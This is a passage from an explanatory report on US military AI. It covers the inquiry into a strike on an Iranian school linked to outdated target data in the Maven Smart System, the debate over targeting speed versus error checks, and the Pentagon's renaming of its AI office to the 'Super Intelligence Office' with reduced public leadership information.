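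That is a plausible reason for a long inquiry, but other details suggest less willingness to investigate. According to Crust News, CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, and quoted an official who said that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) noted that the military almost immediately had evidence of what had happened.

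In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether MSS had identified the school as a target. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay private until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

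Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

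The case that precautions failed is strong, because the school was easy to identify and the military had years to do it. The Asser Institute went further, arguing that the failure was so obvious it would be hard to deny the targeting staff had at least knowingly accepted the risk. Whether they did depends on what particular people knew, and only the investigators have interviewed them.

Blame is also hard to assign because the Pentagon divided the work among several organizations. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the database, Central Command chose the target and fired, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) still shared responsibility for MSS with the CDAO. Nine days after the strike, Feinberg ordered the CDAO to take over the whole system. That should make it clearer who answers for the software in future, but the database remains with the Defense Intelligence Agency.

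### Does speed require fewer checks?

Hegseth argues that the United States is in a race, and that a model tested for a year is out of date by the time troops get it. He wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and send out improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. Delay can also be deadly, because a mobile missile launcher that drives away during a legal review may fire on a US base an hour later.

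People are also an imperfect safeguard. Cameron Stanley said of analysts who watch drone video all day that "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". CSIS inferred from the design of MSS that it can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor", because users can validate the AI's labels. That would be true only if users caught most of the errors, and nobody has published how many they catch.

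Learning from use works well for a chatbot, whose user can often see that an answer is wrong, but less well for a strike, because the military may never learn whom it killed unless someone investigates. The military had a preliminary finding on Minab within two weeks, but Central Command received the fuller investigation's findings only in April, when the 38-day bombing campaign was over or nearly so. Anything learned only from the fuller investigation came too late to apply to the other targets on the list.

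Speed also multiplies errors that nobody has measured. If one record in 200 is badly out of date, a command that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong target about every two days. At 1,000 strikes a day, it will hit about five wrong targets daily. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, and that a flaw in a system that does so much of the work can lead to "outsized problems".

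Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst who commented on the military's data problems in 2018, has advised the government on reducing civilian harm. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies current procedures can make the same errors faster. He thought "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

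Lewis has the better argument for targets like the school. A building does not move, so the military can check it before a war and loses nothing by checking again. Hegseth's argument is stronger for mobile launchers and for office software, where a mistake is usually easier to reverse. The campaign also did not always need more speed. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

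Analysts could measure errors without slowing down strikes by taking a random sample of completed strikes, comparing each target with later evidence and publishing the share that was wrong, with and without AI support. Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would protect civilians, so suppliers do not build them. If nobody had checked a fixed target's record for a year, for example, one such feature could hold the target back until an analyst had looked at a new picture of it.

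## What did the November 2026 renaming change?

The Pentagon renamed the CDAO because President Trump had ordered the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As far as outsiders can tell, the office kept its legal duties, its place in the hierarchy and its contracts. But the public can now learn less about it. Its website names two leaders instead of nine, and officials will not say who runs the Maven Smart System.

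### The president's new term for AI

Trump was promoting the term "Super Intelligence" about a week before he made it official. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called this an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, outlined the administration's approach to "SI" in a speech to the United Nations Security Council. Trump signed the executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September after meeting technology executives at the White House, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

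The order directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a passage under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting. But the order sets no deadline for the switch, and agencies do not have to rewrite documents they have already issued.

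Researchers and AI companies have long used "superintelligence", usually written as one word, for something that does not yet exist. Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the term typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Guy Zidkia, who heads the company mylo AI, told her it would surpass "the best human minds across virtually every field".

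Trump's order uses a much broader definition, taken from an existing law on artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people have set. For example, software that the JAIC developed in 2018 and 2019 would count as "super intelligence" under the order, even though it could only predict when helicopters would need maintenance.

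### The reasons and the objections

The White House argued that current AI far exceeds what people imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence". It said the most advanced systems now help people do things that were previously impossible, rather than just imitating or automating parts of human thought. On 4 December Trump called the new name "much more accurate", but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Vincent reported that the president and his staff also suggested the term would commit the government to developing AI faster than its adversaries.

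The argument about accuracy is somewhat persuasive for the most advanced models, but the order applies the name to every AI system, including simple ones. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Zidkia was more sympathetic. He thought the name reflected the industry's move from specialized programs toward more versatile ones, even if it did not create a new technology.

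Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". If Trump wanted to reassure the public, "super intelligence" was an odd choice, because people often use the word when they warn about losing control of AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people.

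The two meanings can also cause practical confusion. In the same week as Trump's remarks, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He presumably meant the hypothetical kind, but under the order's definition, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover GenAI.mil, the Maven Smart System and the helicopter software.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to the order by telling state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached, or almost reached, true superintelligence. The order binds only the executive branch, so members of Congress are free to ignore it.

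Companies that work for the government therefore have to deal with both terms. Soon after Trump signed the order, Jennifer Dickey, a data privacy and AI lawyer, noted that a company might find "SI" in a federal document and "AI" in the state laws, contracts and internal rules that apply to the same product (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*). The order gives the two terms the same meaning, but she warned that they might not be interchangeable in every legal setting.

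Agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. The State Department told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Yet Giella found "AI" four times on a department page about what it calls its main "Super Intelligence" effort. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

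### The announcement of 13 November

The Pentagon announced the office's new name about six weeks after the order. The Super Intelligence Office also got a new logo, new social media accounts and a new web address, SI.mil, which replaced AI.mil. Newsroom America reported that the change would spread through the department's digital systems, applications and headquarters over the following weeks. The cost of the change is unconfirmed.

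Cameron Stanley called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said that the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The second claim is true of GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System, which are both in wide use, but less so of newer projects such as the drone swarms and Agent Network.

Stanley also said the office would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure military superiority, but did not explain "sovereign". In discussions of AI, the word usually means that a country controls the technology it depends on. The Pentagon controls its own data, but private companies own the models on GenAI.mil and probably the software that the Maven Smart System runs on.

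The old name covered "digital" work as well as AI, and the office's former website gave its mission as speeding up the adoption of "data, analytics, and artificial intelligence". The new name mentions neither data nor analytics. The office is probably not giving them up, because Newsroom America's account of the release names two programs, the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System.

That account omits GenAI.mil, even though the office claims credit for launching it and far more people use it than Maven or the War Data Platform. The most likely explanation is administrative. On the former website, Maven and the War Data Platform each had a program director, while GenAI.mil was one of the seven pace-setting projects and had no director on the list of leaders. The release also promised that all "existing operational programs" would continue, which should include GenAI.mil. Its name still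 contains "AI", and whether the Pentagon plans to change that is unconfirmed.

### What stayed the same?

The Pentagon promised that programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) described the renaming as a change in "the name, not the mission". The table compares the promise with what was known by early December.

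| Part of the office | Position after the renaming | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties and powers | The same laws apply | Congress |
| Reporting line | No change announced; still under Research and Engineering | The secretary or deputy secretary, unless Congress fixes it in law |
| Budget | No transfer of money announced; names of future budget lines unconfirmed | Congress, which approves the money |
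| Contracts | Existing contracts remain valid | The Pentagon and its suppliers |
| Leadership | Stanley and Andy Mapes remain; Maven's director has reportedly left | The Pentagon |
| Public information | Two named leaders on the website, down from nine | The Pentagon |

The renaming did not change the office's legal duties. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are until Congress or an agency changes them. The legal title also remains "chief digital and AI officer". The Treasury and three other departments have renamed their chief AI officers "chief SI officers", but it is unconfirmed whether the title Stanley uses has changed.

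The reporting line is less secure because, even after the renaming, it depends on a memo from Feinberg that he or his successor could replace without asking Congress.

For suppliers, the main change so far is that the office has moved its purchasing information and partnership pages to SI.mil. Wiley expected agencies to start using "SI" in new solicitations. Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System and Accenture's order for the War Data Platform do not need new wording. Hegseth's rule that contracts for "AI services" must permit any lawful use should also still apply, since calling a product "SI" is unlikely to exempt it. Vincent's account of the renaming mentions no canceled program or contract.

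When the Pentagon moved the office in 2025, a defense official made a similar promise, telling MeriTalk that the CDAO would carry out all its statutory responsibilities "without disruption". The office kept those duties, but within seven months it had a new head, seven new projects and orders to take over Maven. Leaders can change much of the office without touching its legal duties, so the November 2026 promise is a poor guide to what it will look like in a year.

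### What Congress could still change

Trump's order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Whether he met the deadline is unconfirmed. Congress would have to pass the proposal before it had legal force.

The definition of "super intelligence" matters more to the office than its logo. The office's work would not change if Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and kept the same meaning, but if Congress adopted the researchers' meaning, almost nothing the Super Intelligence Office runs would qualify. Wiley thought the proposal might also affect the laws that authorize federal AI research and technical standards, which many other agencies use.

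Congress has used the annual defense authorization bill for earlier changes to the JAIC and the CDAO, and it would be the natural place to write the office's new name into law. Congress could also use the bill to restore the direct reporting line that the office lost in 2025. It is unconfirmed whether the pending bill for fiscal 2027 mentions the office.

### What the website no longer shows

Before the renaming, the office's website listed nine leaders by name. Besides Stanley and Mapes, they were the chief of staff, the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform, and the deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise and policy. At least two, Mapes and enterprise deputy David Jin, were serving in an acting capacity. The site also described each of the seven pace-setting projects.

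The office then redesigned the site in several stages. Vincent reported that by 24 November its leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes, and that the redesign had removed basic details of the office's priorities and structure. Pentagon spokespeople did not give her an updated account of how the office was organized. The chart she linked to dates from February 2025, before the reorganizations of 2025 and 2026.

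A name missing from the website does not prove that the person has left. Liz Chirico's name also disappeared, but Vincent did not report that she had stopped running the War Data Platform. There is stronger evidence that Colonel Molly Solsbury has stopped directing Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that she no longer held the job, less than four months after DefenseScoop reported her appointment. The Pentagon did not directly answer when Vincent asked who was running Maven, and would not confirm Solsbury's current role.

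If the source is right, the reason for Solsbury's departure is unconfirmed. Army officers change jobs regularly, so it may have been routine, and only the timing connects it to the renaming. But it came at an awkward moment, when the Pentagon was asking Congress for much more money to expand Maven and had not shown that the system's move to the office was complete.

### Should the Pentagon say who is in charge?

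Savan Kong, who was the Pentagon's first chief experience officer and now runs an AI startup, told Vincent that reorganizing was normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". He and others said that Congress, companies and the troops who depend on the office's tools need to know who is accountable for those tools. In Kong's view, being open about leadership builds trust during a transition, and removing that information makes the change harder.

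A former military official said that AI plays a growing part in planning and carrying out missions, and that without transparency there was "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied". Publishing a director's name would give lawmakers someone to question about a specific failure, though it would not prevent misuse by itself. Lawmakers could ask, for example, whether Maven shows its users how old a target record is.

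The Pentagon has not publicly explained why it removed the names. The redesign may be unfinished, in which case the names could return. Officials may also worry that foreign intelligence services will target people who work on military AI. That would be reasonable for some junior staff, but the office had published Solsbury's name and job on its own website a few months earlier, so hiding them now would do little to protect her. It could protect a successor, though the Pentagon publicly names many officials with more sensitive jobs, including the commanders who order strikes.

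Military users can probably still find Maven's director through internal channels, so the lack of information mainly affects outsiders. For example, a small company that wants to connect its software to Maven no longer knows whom to contact, while Palantir already works with the program's staff every day.
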